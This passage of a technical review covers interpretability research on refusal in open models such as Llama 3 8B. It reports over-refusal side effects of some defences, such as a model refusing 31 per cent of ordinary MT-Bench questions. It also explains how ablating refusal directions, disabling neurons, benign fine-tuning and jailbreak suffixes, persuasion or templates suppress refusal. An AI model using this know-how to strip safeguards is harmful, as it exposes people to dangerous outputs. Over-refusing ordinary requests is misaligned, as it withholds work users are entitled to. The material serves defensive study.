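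In three of the other models, Chu and colleagues tested whether detection heads respond specifically to harm or to any unusual or alarming word. The heads wrote much more along the refusal direction for harmful requests than for harmless requests that sound harmful, or for difficult mathematics and knowledge questions. In Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.065 for harmful requests and 0.017 for harmless ones that sound harmful. The refusal heads were less selective, with 0.235 for harmful requests and 0.148 for ordinary neutral prompts, so most of their output along the direction is present even when the request is innocent.

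### Neurons that respond to harm

Work on safety neurons goes back to at least 2024, when Wei and colleagues looked for weights whose removal damaged safety but not general ability. According to later papers, the team found that these weights made up only about 3 per cent of the parameters, and that MLP layers separated safety from general ability better than attention did.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, used neurons that respond to harmful prompts as a defence against jailbreaks. Their selection doesn't use a refusal direction. They recorded every neuron at the last token of 200 harmful HarmBench prompts, 200 harmless Alpaca prompts and 200 MMLU questions, then narrowed the field in four steps:

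1. They kept neurons whose average activation was higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.
2. They kept those whose difference was statistically significant, after a correction for testing so many neurons.
3. They dropped neurons that also responded strongly to the MMLU questions.
4. They ranked the rest by how well each neuron alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, measured by AUC, and kept the top 2,500.

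In Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B, the number of selected neurons rose sharply around layers 8 to 14 and peaked at layers 12 to 16. In Qwen2.5 7B, most of them were in layers 15 to 21. All three models had very few in their early layers. The Qwen peak is also later relative to model depth, because Qwen has 28 layers and the two Llama models have 32.

To test the neurons, the researchers held each one at its average value for harmful prompts while the model wrote its reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks from 33.1 to 0.3 per cent. It also raised the share of ordinary questions the model refused in MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from zero to 31.3 per cent. When the researchers held only the top 1,000 neurons this way, the attacks succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time and the model refused 8.8 per cent of the MT-Bench questions.

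So these neurons can cause refusal, but the experiment doesn't establish that they are necessary for it. It also doesn't show that each selected neuron matters, since a few hundred of them might produce most of the effect.

A smaller study of Llama 3 8B, *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), disabled neurons instead. It introduced a visual tool that uses gradients to find neurons that are important for safe replies to jailbreak prompts but not for ordinary tasks. A security researcher who tried the tool saw that successful and failed jailbreaks separated in the middle of the network, and he or she focused on layer 11. Disabling the neurons across all layers that seemed to counteract harm lowered the model's safety score from 0.6 to 0.2.

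The researcher also disabled the neurons that seemed to promote harm. This should have made the model safer, but the score fell to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons support refusal indirectly, by influencing neurons in later layers. The drop was small and came from one exploratory session, but if the explanation is right, the sign of a neuron's projection can mispredict the direction of its effect.

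### Attention weights or MLP weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, instead copied some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. They then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. If the hybrid starts to refuse, the copied weights must contain something needed for refusal.

They used two such pairs. One contains Llama 3.1 8B and a safety-trained relative, and the other contains a 28-layer reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its safety-trained version, RealSafe. For each pair and each of three benchmarks, they chose 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other one answered. Added up over the benchmarks, the hybrids refused this many of 90 prompts:

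| Weights copied | Llama 3.1 8B pair | RealSafe pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention, all layers | 5 | 17 |
| MLP, all layers | 42 | 63 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 only | 3 | 20 |
| Attention and MLP, first half of the layers | 30 | 29 |
| Attention and MLP, second half of the layers | 2 | 38 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying the attention weights in both pairs. On a larger set of 100 harmful prompts, the RealSafe hybrid with copied MLP weights refused 61, while the one with copied attention weights refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 prompts from a set of 100 harmless ones that were chosen because the two original models disagreed on them.

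The comparison isn't quite even, because each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million MLP weights and only 42 million attention weights. Copying the MLPs therefore replaces about four times as much of the model. This may not account for the whole difference, but a fairer test would copy equal numbers of weights.

In the Llama pair, neither the attention weights nor the MLP weights alone were enough to reproduce all the refusals. Between them, the two hybrids refused at most 47 of the 90 prompts, all of which the safety-trained model refused. The other refusals must depend on both kinds of weight working together or on weights that neither hybrid received, such as the token embeddings. It's also unclear how much training separates the two Llama models. Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained one as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but call the other Llama-3.1-8B. If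 that is the base model, the copied weights also include the effects of Meta's assistant training.

### The case for layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and built hybrids by repeatedly adding the block that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and benchmark. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated at this depth.

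The count of six out of six overstates the evidence. Two of the six were ties on refusals, which the researchers settled by counting other safe answers. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 produced three refusals across the three benchmarks (two, one and none), while the best other block produced one in total. The replies also involved some randomness, so this difference doesn't establish anything about Llama 3.1 8B.

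The RealSafe pair gives better evidence, but layers 8 to 11 don't stand out much there either. That block produced 13 refusals on the set of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. A count of 13 has a standard error of about 3, so the two blocks may transfer refusal equally well. In the coarser hybrids, the first half of the network transferred nearly all the refusal behaviour in the Llama pair, but the second half transferred more in the RealSafe pair, producing 44 refusals on the larger set compared with 24 for the first half.

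A block's rank also depends on which blocks have already been added. In one of the Llama searches, the researchers added the eight blocks one at a time, and the number of refusals after each step was 2, 4, 7, 12, 11, 10, 12 and 21. Layers 20 to 23 were added last, so this method ranked them as the least important block, yet adding them produced nine more refusals, the largest increase of any step. These layers may well use something the earlier blocks supply.

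### Reading the signal where a component writes it

Attention layers may still write a refusal signal, even though the transplant favours MLP weights. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, examined what each layer adds before it merges into the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the attention output alone. Adding this direction made the models resist jailbreaks, whereas adding one computed from the residual stream produced degenerate text.

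They then held the direction and its strength fixed and varied only where they added it. Adding it to the attention output reduced jailbreaks about as much as adding it to the residual stream. The effect depended instead on where they had measured the direction, which makes sense if a single layer's output contains less unrelated material than the residual stream, which sums the outputs of many layers. A direction from the MLP output worked as well as one from the attention output, so the signal is available from both.

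Bosco and Srinivasan's residual-stream direction failed, which is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' results and with the layer-skipping replication, where adding such a direction to Llama 3.1 8B caused coherent refusals at one length but not at another. The result may therefore depend heavily on layer and strength. Bosco and Srinivasan probably found that their own direction was worse, not that every such direction fails.

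They also found a similar signal in Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads and moves information between tokens by a recurrent update. Removing a direction transferred from a transformer made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests. Refusal therefore doesn't require attention heads, though Llama 3 8B may rely on them, since attention is the only way it can move information from the request to the template tokens.

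### Why the layer ranges disagree

The claims about particular components are easier to compare together:

| Component | Layers | Model | Selection rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Middle to upper | Llama 3 8B and three others | Largest write, in either direction, along the refusal direction | Huang and colleagues |
| Detection heads | Early and middle | Llama 3 8B and five others | Extra attention to a harmful word | Chu and colleagues |
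| Refusal heads | Late | Llama 3 8B and five others | Largest write along a direction taken from replies | Chu and colleagues |
| MLP neurons | Middle to late | Llama 3 8B and five others | Largest write along a direction taken from replies | Chu and colleagues |
| MLP neurons | Around 11 | Llama 3 8B | Importance for safe replies, measured by gradients | Zhang and colleagues |
| MLP weights | 8–11 | Llama 3.1 8B and RealSafe | Refusals gained by copying weights | Zong and colleagues |
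| MLP neurons | 12–16 | Llama 3.1 8B | Best separation of harmful and harmless prompts | *Tripwire* |
| MLP neurons | 15–21 | Qwen2.5 7B | Best separation of harmful and harmless prompts | *Tripwire* |

Neurons at layers 12 to 16 may respond to what layers 8 to 11 write, but these studies don't establish that link. Layers 8 to 11 come just before the point where Arditi and colleagues found their vector in Llama 3 8B, and the 2024 work on "safety layers" in the same model covers much the same depth. However, the transplant evidence from Llama is too thin to support the role of layers 8 to 11, and none of these studies tested whether the neurons depend on those layers.

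The results differ most between two 28-layer Qwen models. The transplant ranked layers 8 to 11 first in RealSafe, while *Tripwire*'s neurons in Qwen2.5 7B hardly appear before layer 13. These results are compatible because, as Zong and colleagues point out, a transplant shows where a model stores safety training, not how it computes a refusal. If training changed an MLP at layer 9 so that it wrote a marker that late neurons already responded to, copying layer 9 would transfer the refusals, but a search for neurons that respond to harm would find the late ones.

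Selection by projection has a different weakness. It can find only components that write along the direction the researchers chose in advance. If Llama 3 8B has several refusal directions, as the searches for concept cones suggest, projecting onto each one may select a different set of heads.

The length of the direction can also affect the result, because Chu and colleagues' formula multiplies each component's output by the full difference vector at its layer without first scaling that vector to length one. Activations and the differences between them tend to grow longer in later layers. A head whose output has a component of 2 along the direction scores 2 where the vector has length 1, but 20 where it has length 10. The formula may therefore account for some of the tendency of refusal heads to appear in later layers.

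Every list of top components also needs a cut-off. The statistical test in *Tripwire* can't provide one, because almost every neuron's activation differs significantly between harmful and harmless prompts. With 200 prompts in each group, a difference of only 0.3 standard deviations gives a test statistic of 3, which would usually count as significant. *Tripwire* therefore fixes the number of neurons in advance. An older method, which picks neurons by their probe weights, selected 10,811 in Llama 3.1 8B at its stricter threshold and 17,234 at its looser one.

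Removing many components at once also hides whether they are redundant. Chu and colleagues zeroed the 1 per cent of components with the highest scores in Llama 3 8B, which cut the rate of safe replies to prompts with adversarial suffixes from 75 to 2 per cent. Zeroing the same share in Llama 2 7B lowered the rate only from 54 to 40 per cent. They conclude that the components aren't redundant, but removing both late components in the toy example would also stop refusal, even though each can fully replace the other.

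Amplifying the components gives a further warning about cut-offs. Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the detection heads in Llama 3 8B and multiplied that of the refusal heads by different amounts. These are the shares of safe replies to prompts with adversarial suffixes:

| Share of heads selected | Refusal heads doubled | Tripled | Quadrupled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 1% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
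| Top 3% | 99% | 90% | 49% |
| Top 5% | 99% | 68% | 2% |

The selected heads evidently do more than promote refusal, since amplifying more of them can make the model less safe. Doubling both kinds of head at the 5 per cent cut-off gave 99 per cent safe replies but also lowered the model's MMLU score from 66.6 to 54.9.

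## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

To see which parts safety training changed, researchers compare a model's weights and activations before and after a stage of training. A ranking of heads or neurons can't show this because it describes the finished model. Meta published only two versions of Llama 3 8B, the base model and the Instruct model. In between, it taught the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so a difference between the two versions may be unrelated to safety.

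For *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models of their own so that they would have the weights from just before and just after safety training.

### An artificial version of refusal

Each input in their task combines two operators with a string of symbols. An operator is a fixed rule that replaces every symbol with another one, and the model has to apply both operators and write out the result. Jain and colleagues compare this to a request such as "design a bike", where the verb is the operator and the object is the string. Neither part makes an input unsafe by itself, just as designing a bike and telling the history of bombs are harmless but designing a bomb is not. The task therefore has two kinds of string, one unsafe with eight of the ten operators used in safety training and the other unsafe with two.

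For an unsafe input, the right output is a "null" symbol at every position, which stands in for a stock refusal. The models had six layers and about three million parameters. Jain and colleagues first trained them to carry out every instruction, then added safety training by one of three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on the right outputs;
- DPO on pairs of right and wrong outputs;
- unlearning, which trains on the right output and also pushes down the probability of the wrong one.

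All three methods produced task accuracy of at least 98.6 per cent on safe inputs and 99.6 per cent on unsafe ones.

To see what had changed inside the models, Jain and colleagues averaged the MLP activations for safe inputs and for unsafe inputs at each layer. They then measured how much further a given activation *a* was from the unsafe average than from the safe one:

$$\tau(a) = \lVert a - \mu_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert a - \mu_{\text{safe}} \rVert$$

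τ is an activation's distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe average. After safety training, τ was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, especially in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the safe and unsafe clusters more than supervised fine-tuning did.

The unsafe cluster also changed shape after DPO, with 62 per cent of the variation among unsafe inputs in the last layer lying along a single direction, compared with 12 per cent for safe inputs. This direction describes how unsafe inputs differ from each other. It resembles the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified in chat models, but theirs runs from the harmless average to the harmful one.

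### A null space in two dimensions

Jain and colleagues' explanation for the clusters concerns the first weight matrix in each MLP. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. Its left null space is the set of output directions perpendicular to everything the matrix can produce. Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns an input (*a*, *b*) into (*a* + *b*, 0). It turns (1, −1) into zero, so the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1). The second output number is always zero, so the left null space consists of all multiples of (0, 1).

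Now suppose that a safe request has the activation (3, 0) and an unsafe one has (1, 2). The matrix turns both into (3, 0), and whatever comes next in the network can't tell them apart. Safety training then adds a small change to the weights:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix *W* + Δ*W* still maps the safe request to (3, 0), but it maps the unsafe one to (3, 2). The layer now separates unsafe requests from safe ones along a direction it never used before, without changing its output for safe requests.

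Jain and colleagues report that, in the last two layers of their models, the outputs of Δ*W*, the change in weights from fine-tuning, lay mostly in the left null space of the original weights. Δ*W* also responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. In their abstract, they write that safety training sends unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights, but they measured the left null space.

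The large overlap with the left null space is not very surprising, because almost any change to the weights would show one. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. The left null space takes up the rest, and a random vector has on average three quarters of its squared length there. The comparison with a control is better evidence, because further training on ordinary instructions also changed the weights but produced a smaller overlap.

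They also tested the weight change Δ*W* by replacing the old weights with *W* + αΔ*W* for values of α between 0 and 1.5. The clusters moved further apart as α grew. Values above 1, which exaggerate the effect of the safety training, made the supervised model harder to jailbreak and only slightly reduced its accuracy on safe inputs. The model therefore probably uses Δ*W* to refuse.

### How much of this applies to Llama 3 8B

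For the Llama models, Jain and colleagues wrote 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts that pair a verb with an object, such as composing music or hijacking airplanes. They repeated only some of their checks:

| Finding | Small models | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weight change lies mostly in the left null space | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
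| Activations change more for unsafe inputs than for safe ones | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| The weight change responds mainly to unsafe inputs | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

The Llama 2 results are weaker than they appear in the table. Meta never released an instruction-following Llama 2 without safety training, so Jain and colleagues had to use the base model for the comparison, which they acknowledge limits the analysis. They also had no equivalent of the small-model control. Llama 2's MLPs widen their input as well, so a weight change unrelated to safety would probably overlap with the left null space too.

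Only the clustering result is available for Llama 3 8B. It fits Li and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless prompts separate in the Instruct model but not noticeably in the base model. But τ doubles if all of a layer's activations double in length, so some of its apparent growth with depth may come from longer activations in later layers. The null-space account of Llama 3 8B is a hypothesis taken from a model with three million parameters and only one possible refusal.

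### Refusal directions in base models

Earlier research on toxic language suggested that preference training can leave much of a model intact. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, Lee and colleagues (2024) concluded that DPO teaches a model to bypass the toxic regions of its activation space. That would explain why scaling a few MLP weights restored the toxicity. But a model can avoid toxic language without refusing a request, so this result is only a precedent for work on refusal.

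In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues compared how base and chat models express the refusal direction and found that both express it similarly. They infer that safety training repurposes a direction the base model already has rather than creating a new one.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which researchers extracted a direction from a base model and used it to change the behaviour of the matching chat model. These are the refusal rates for two of the models:

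| Chat model and intervention | None | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, added on harmless prompts | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablated on harmful prompts | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B, added on harmless prompts | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ablated on harmful prompts | 98% | 0% | 87% |

The paper's conclusion that the base direction fails in both models fits Gemma but not Qwen, where ablating that direction removed most of the refusals.

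The Gemma result is consistent with Arditi and colleagues, because a base model can contain the chat model's direction even if its own activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly along another one. Suppose the two groups differ by (4, 3) in the base model and by (0, 5) in the chat model. The chat model's direction is then (0, 1), and it can be detected in the base model because harmful prompts there already score 3 higher along it. But the base model's own direction is (0.8, 0.6), and ablating that from the chat model's difference leaves (−2.4, 3.2). Nearly two thirds of the difference along (0, 1) remains, which may well be enough for the model to refuse.

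On this account, the base model represents something useful for refusal, perhaps that a request involves crime or injury, and chat training strengthens that representation and connects it to the words "I cannot". Li and colleagues' angle measurements on the base version of Llama 3 8B don't rule this out.

### Training a model to accept harmful requests

If chat training connects an existing representation of harm to refusal, later training might remove that connection without changing the representation. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning chat models to accept harmful instructions. The models became more compliant, but the training had little effect on their representation of harmfulness. They therefore propose using that representation to detect unsafe requests, since it would still work after fine-tuning had removed the refusals.

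This is good evidence that a model can lose its refusals without losing the information that a request is harmful, but weaker evidence that the signal is the model's "internal belief". To answer a request, a fine-tuned model still has to represent its subject, such as a weapon. Such training does not push the model to discard this information, so a direction that tracks dangerous subject matter would survive whether or not the model treats the request as wrong. The signal also missed many of the harmful requests that the unmodified Llama 3 8B accepted, which limits its use as a detector.

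### Harmless training that weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even if nobody intends it to. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the correction had about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

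Before fine-tuning on three tasks in sequence, the model complied with 5.8 per cent of harmful HarmBench requests. Afterwards, it complied with 33.5 per cent on average across the six possible task orders. The order mattered a great deal. When science questions came first, training on them raised the rate to only 10.4 per cent, but the sequences that ended with them reached 47.7 per cent on average.

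Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried to protect refusal by mixing in 500 extra examples, of which 350 were harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. In one version, the model learned to imitate a suitable reply to each, refusing the harmful requests and answering the others. In another, it learned to keep its output probabilities on these examples close to those of the original model. They also combined the two methods. After each task, they extracted a new refusal direction from layer 12 at the end-of-turn marker, the location that Arditi and colleagues had selected, and ablated it. These are the final results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three task orders:

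| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal on XSTest | Cosine with original direction | Share of refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5.8% | 4.8% | 1 | 69% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Tasks and imitation | 1.2% | 24.9% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Tasks and matching the original | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Tasks and both methods | 1.4% | 10.5% | 0.992 | 54% |

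The direction did not drift very far, since a cosine of 0.891 corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees and 0.827 to about 34 degrees. The amount of drift doesn't predict how safe the model is, because the version with the most drift had the lowest attack success rate. In Mistral 7B, matching the original model preserved the direction almost perfectly (cosine 0.976), yet 46.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded, because the original Mistral already complied with about half of the harmful requests.

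The 6 per cent figure is the most surprising in the table. After imitation training, Llama 3 8B refused every harmful prompt in the ablation test, and it still refused nearly all of them when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed its own refusal direction. The result held in three training runs with different random seeds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that another direction, or the same kind of direction at another layer, could be responsible for the remaining refusals.

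The method of extracting the direction may also have contributed. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, and the imitation-trained model refused about a quarter of them. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts captures refusal only to the extent that the model refuses one group more than the other. If the refusal signal is 5 on every refused prompt and 0 on every answered one, refusing a quarter of the harmless prompts shrinks the difference from 5 to 3.75. This reduction is too small to explain a fall from 69 to 6 per cent, unless the signal also rose on the harmless prompts that the model still answered.

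Another possibility is that imitation training strengthened several signals at once, so that removing one leaves the model well above its threshold for refusing. Measuring the log-odds of a refusal would test this better than measuring refusal rates.

In the same study, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA, which uses the weight difference between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B as a guide to what safety training changed. Where a later update fits poorly with this difference, SafeLoRA replaces the update with its projection onto the difference. Applied after the task training, the method lowered attack success from 38.3 to 20.3 per cent. It also raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that sound especially alarming, from 11.1 to 43.7 per cent.

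The original model had rates of 5.8 and 72.4 per cent on these two tests, so the projection moved each rate a little over halfway back to its original value. The projection may simply have undone about half of the fine-tuning, so these results do not establish that the weight difference isolates safety. Testing whether the model could still do its new tasks after the projection would help to settle this, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not do so.

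### When the best layer and token change

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado held the layer and token fixed. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, instead repeated Arditi and colleagues' full selection procedure on models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. In all five, the best direction came from a different place than in the original chat model:

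| Model | Fine-tuned for | Original layer and token | New layer and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 14, −1 | 13, −5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Law | 14, −1 | 12, −2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Finance | 14, −1 | 12, −5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | 31, −1 | 21, −1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | 31, −1 | 31, −5 |

The selected layer can shift after fine-tuning even if refusal hasn't moved. If two candidates have nearly equal scores, a slight change to the model can change which one scores higher. This could easily explain the shifts of one or two layers in Llama 2, but the ten-layer shift in Gemma is harder to explain this way. To tell whether refusal moved, one would have to compare the scores of the old and new candidates in the fine-tuned model.

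There is some evidence that the original model's refusal direction still worked after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues edited one layer of the medical Llama 2 to amplify its output along a chosen direction. Amplifying the original model's direction at the new layer cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 31 to 4 per cent, while amplifying the fine-tuned model's own direction there cut it only to 25 per cent.

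They also examined why the refusal signal had weakened in this model. Layer 13 wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than it did in the original model. When they separated the effect of the layer's weights from the effect of its input, they found that almost none of the loss came from the weights. Layer 13 could still write the signal but received less of what triggers it from earlier layers. Someone who looked only for the layer where the signal had faded would have wrongly identified layer 13 as the cause. This result comes from a single Llama 2 model, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B may not lose the signal in the same way.

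### Is safety training shallow?

Researchers often describe safety training as shallow. Some mean that it changes few weights, others that it affects only the first few tokens of a reply, and others that it is easy to reverse. Training could be shallow in one of these senses but not the others.

Jain and colleagues come closest to the claim about weights, since they say that safety training "minimally" transforms the MLPs. They show that the change is specialised for unsafe inputs, but not that it is small or confined to a few places. The weight transplants between two Llama 3.1 models suggest that the change is spread across layers, since transplanting any single block of four layers carried over only a few refusals at most. A small number of important weights in every layer could produce the same result, so the claim remains open, but it has little support for Llama models so far.

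According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's summary, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of the reply, where later fine-tuning can easily change the model's choices. Llama 3 8B's uniform "I cannot" is consistent with this. But it doesn't follow that refusal is shallow in the network, because a refusal that appears mainly in the opening words can still depend on a long computation before the reply starts.

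Jain and colleagues' task wasn't designed to test whether safety training still holds once an answer has begun, because a refusal there fills the whole output, but one result may bear on the question. On unsafe inputs, a model with supervised safety training scored 99.8 per cent at writing the null symbol and 51.6 per cent at carrying out the instruction. These add up to more than 100, so they can't describe the same outputs. If Jain and colleagues scored each symbol after supplying the correct earlier ones, as researchers often do, the model got about half of the answer right once it had been started. The scores for carrying out the instruction were 11.8 per cent with DPO and 5.0 per cent with unlearning, which would mean that how well safety training holds after an answer has begun depends on the method.

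The evidence that refusal is easy to reverse is much stronger. Training on 5,000 examples of code alone raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate by 22.9 points. The LoRA corrections changed only attention weights, even though the transplants suggest that MLPs hold most of what safety training stored. Fine-tuning can apparently weaken refusal without changing MLP weights, by changing the MLPs' inputs, much as the medical Llama 2 lost its signal before layer 13.

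The reversal was only partial. After training on all three tasks, Llama 3 8B still refused 64 per cent of the harmful prompts in the ablation test, and its attack success rate on AdvBench averaged 12.8 per cent. Adding 500 examples was enough to prevent the loss, and refusal may also be easy to restore. Chhabra and colleagues wrote the original refusal direction back into the weights of the finance version of Gemma 2 9B without retraining. The model's compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21 per cent to zero, while its refusals of harmless ones rose by 1.3 percentage points.

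## Measurements on jailbroken prompts

A jailbreak changes the prompt so that a model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing them. Researchers have measured model internals mainly on three families of jailbreak. Optimised suffixes are odd-looking strings added after the request. Persuasion rewrites the request as a reasonable-sounding appeal. Templates surround the request with other text, such as instructions to play a role.

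Jailbreak prompts that look very different may still act on the same internal signal. Alternatively, one family might keep the model from recognising that a request is harmful, while another leaves that recognition intact but blocks the refusal that normally follows. In that case, a defence that restores one signal might stop some families but not others.

### How a suffix lowers the refusal signal

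Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and the refusal direction.

The similarity was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with random strings. With the suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless Alpaca instructions. The random strings serve as a control, showing that adding nonsense to the end of a prompt isn't enough to lower the similarity.

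To find out why the signal fell, they examined the eight attention heads that write most along the refusal direction on harmful requests. With the suffix in place, these heads wrote much less along that direction, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. The shift in attention could cause the drop in output. Suppose a head puts 80 per cent of its attention on the request, which would contribute 10 along the refusal direction at full attention, and the rest on text that contributes nothing. The head writes 8. If a suffix reduces the attention on the request to 20 per cent, the head writes 2, even though the request is unchanged.

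The attention shift might be a side effect. The suffix could also change what earlier layers pass to these heads. One test would be to force the heads' attention back onto the request and see whether refusal returns. Arditi and colleagues stress that they examined only one model and one suffix, and that they don't have a full explanation.

The closest evidence from Llama 3 8B comes from Chu and colleagues, who amplified the attention heads that attend to harmful words and made the model much safer against jailbreak suffixes. This fits the idea that suffixes weaken a signal from the request, but strengthening that signal would probably help against other kinds of interference too.

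### Does the model still register harm?

An earlier study seems to contradict the Qwen result. Zou, Phan and colleagues extracted a direction for harmfulness in *Representation Engineering* (2023), and Arditi and colleagues report that adversarial suffixes did not significantly alter it. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery write that the same work showed that Vicuna, an older open chat model, could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions under two kinds of effective jailbreak.

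The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Suppose a plain harmful request scores 5 on both, and adding a suffix lowers refusal to 0 but leaves harmfulness at 5. Measuring refusal would then reproduce the result of Arditi and colleagues, while measuring harmfulness would reproduce the result of Zou and colleagues.

Because tokens attend only backwards, a jailbreak suffix cannot change what the model computes about harm at the tokens of the request. Experiments are needed to find out whether the tokens after the suffix still pick up that information.

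Zhao and colleagues examined such tokens for all three families. They averaged their clustering score over all layers to get a harmfulness score at the end of the request and a refusal score at the end of the template. A positive score indicates harm at the first position and refusal at the second.

Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, while the harmfulness score stayed high for some prompts. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm, but that persuasion can reverse that judgement.

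The paper doesn't name the model used in this comparison, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about Llama 3 8B. It also says that each pattern occurs in some cases, but not how often. The detector results are more informative because they list each model separately.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues' detector flags a prompt whenever its harmfulness score is above zero. They needed 200 examples, half of them harmful, to find the cluster centres. They then ran the detector on prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model and compared it with Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text. These are the shares of jailbroken prompts that each method flagged:

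| Jailbreak family | Llama 3 8B's activations | Llama Guard 3, same prompts | Llama 2 7B's activations | Qwen2 7B's activations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suffixes | 91.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.0% | 6.8% | 41.6% | 75.0% |
| Templates | 100.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

The suffix results support the reconciliation well. In all three models, at least 90% of successful suffix jailbreaks still had a positive harmfulness score. In these prompts, the request presumably ends where the suffix ends, so information about harm survived at a token the suffix could have affected.

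Persuasion lowered the signal more often, but in Llama 3 8B nearly two thirds of the persuasive prompts still registered as harmful. Persuasion may work by making the request register as safe in about a third of the successful prompts, but this does not seem to explain the rest.

The scores may also be low because a persuasive rewrite can ask for something milder than the original did. Zhao and colleagues report counting refusals by looking for stock phrases. If they selected the jailbroken prompts in the same way, some "successes" may be harmless answers to softened requests, and a low harmfulness score would be correct for those prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 6.8 per cent of the jailbroken prompts, which could be because it missed disguised harm or because some of the requests had become less harmful. Using a judge to score the replies for harm would help to distinguish these explanations.

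Detection rates differ most between models for template jailbreaks. The activation detector caught all of them in Llama 3 8B but only about half in Qwen2, where Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4 per cent. The claim that templates leave the harmfulness signal intact therefore describes the two Llama models fairly well but Qwen2 poorly.

Every prompt in the table is harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100 per cent throughout. One check is to test the detectors on the harmless XSTest questions that Llama 3 8B refuses. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged half of them, far more than the activation detector did, so the activation detector was not simply more prone to flagging prompts. A harder check would put a bread recipe inside the same role-play templates. If the detector flagged that as well, it would be reacting to the template, and its perfect score would be weak evidence that the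 model still registered the harm in the request. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can fail on examples outside its domain.

### A direction that different jailbreaks share

Ball and colleagues covered far more jailbreak families, with 25 types and 352 harmful requests. They studied Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and two Vicuna models. They used Llama 3 8B only to judge the replies.

For each type of jailbreak, a difference-in-means vector was computed from middle-layer activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak, taken at the marker that ends the instruction. The vectors all had positive cosine similarities with each other, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, even though the jailbreaks included fictional settings, demands about style and meaningless suffixes.

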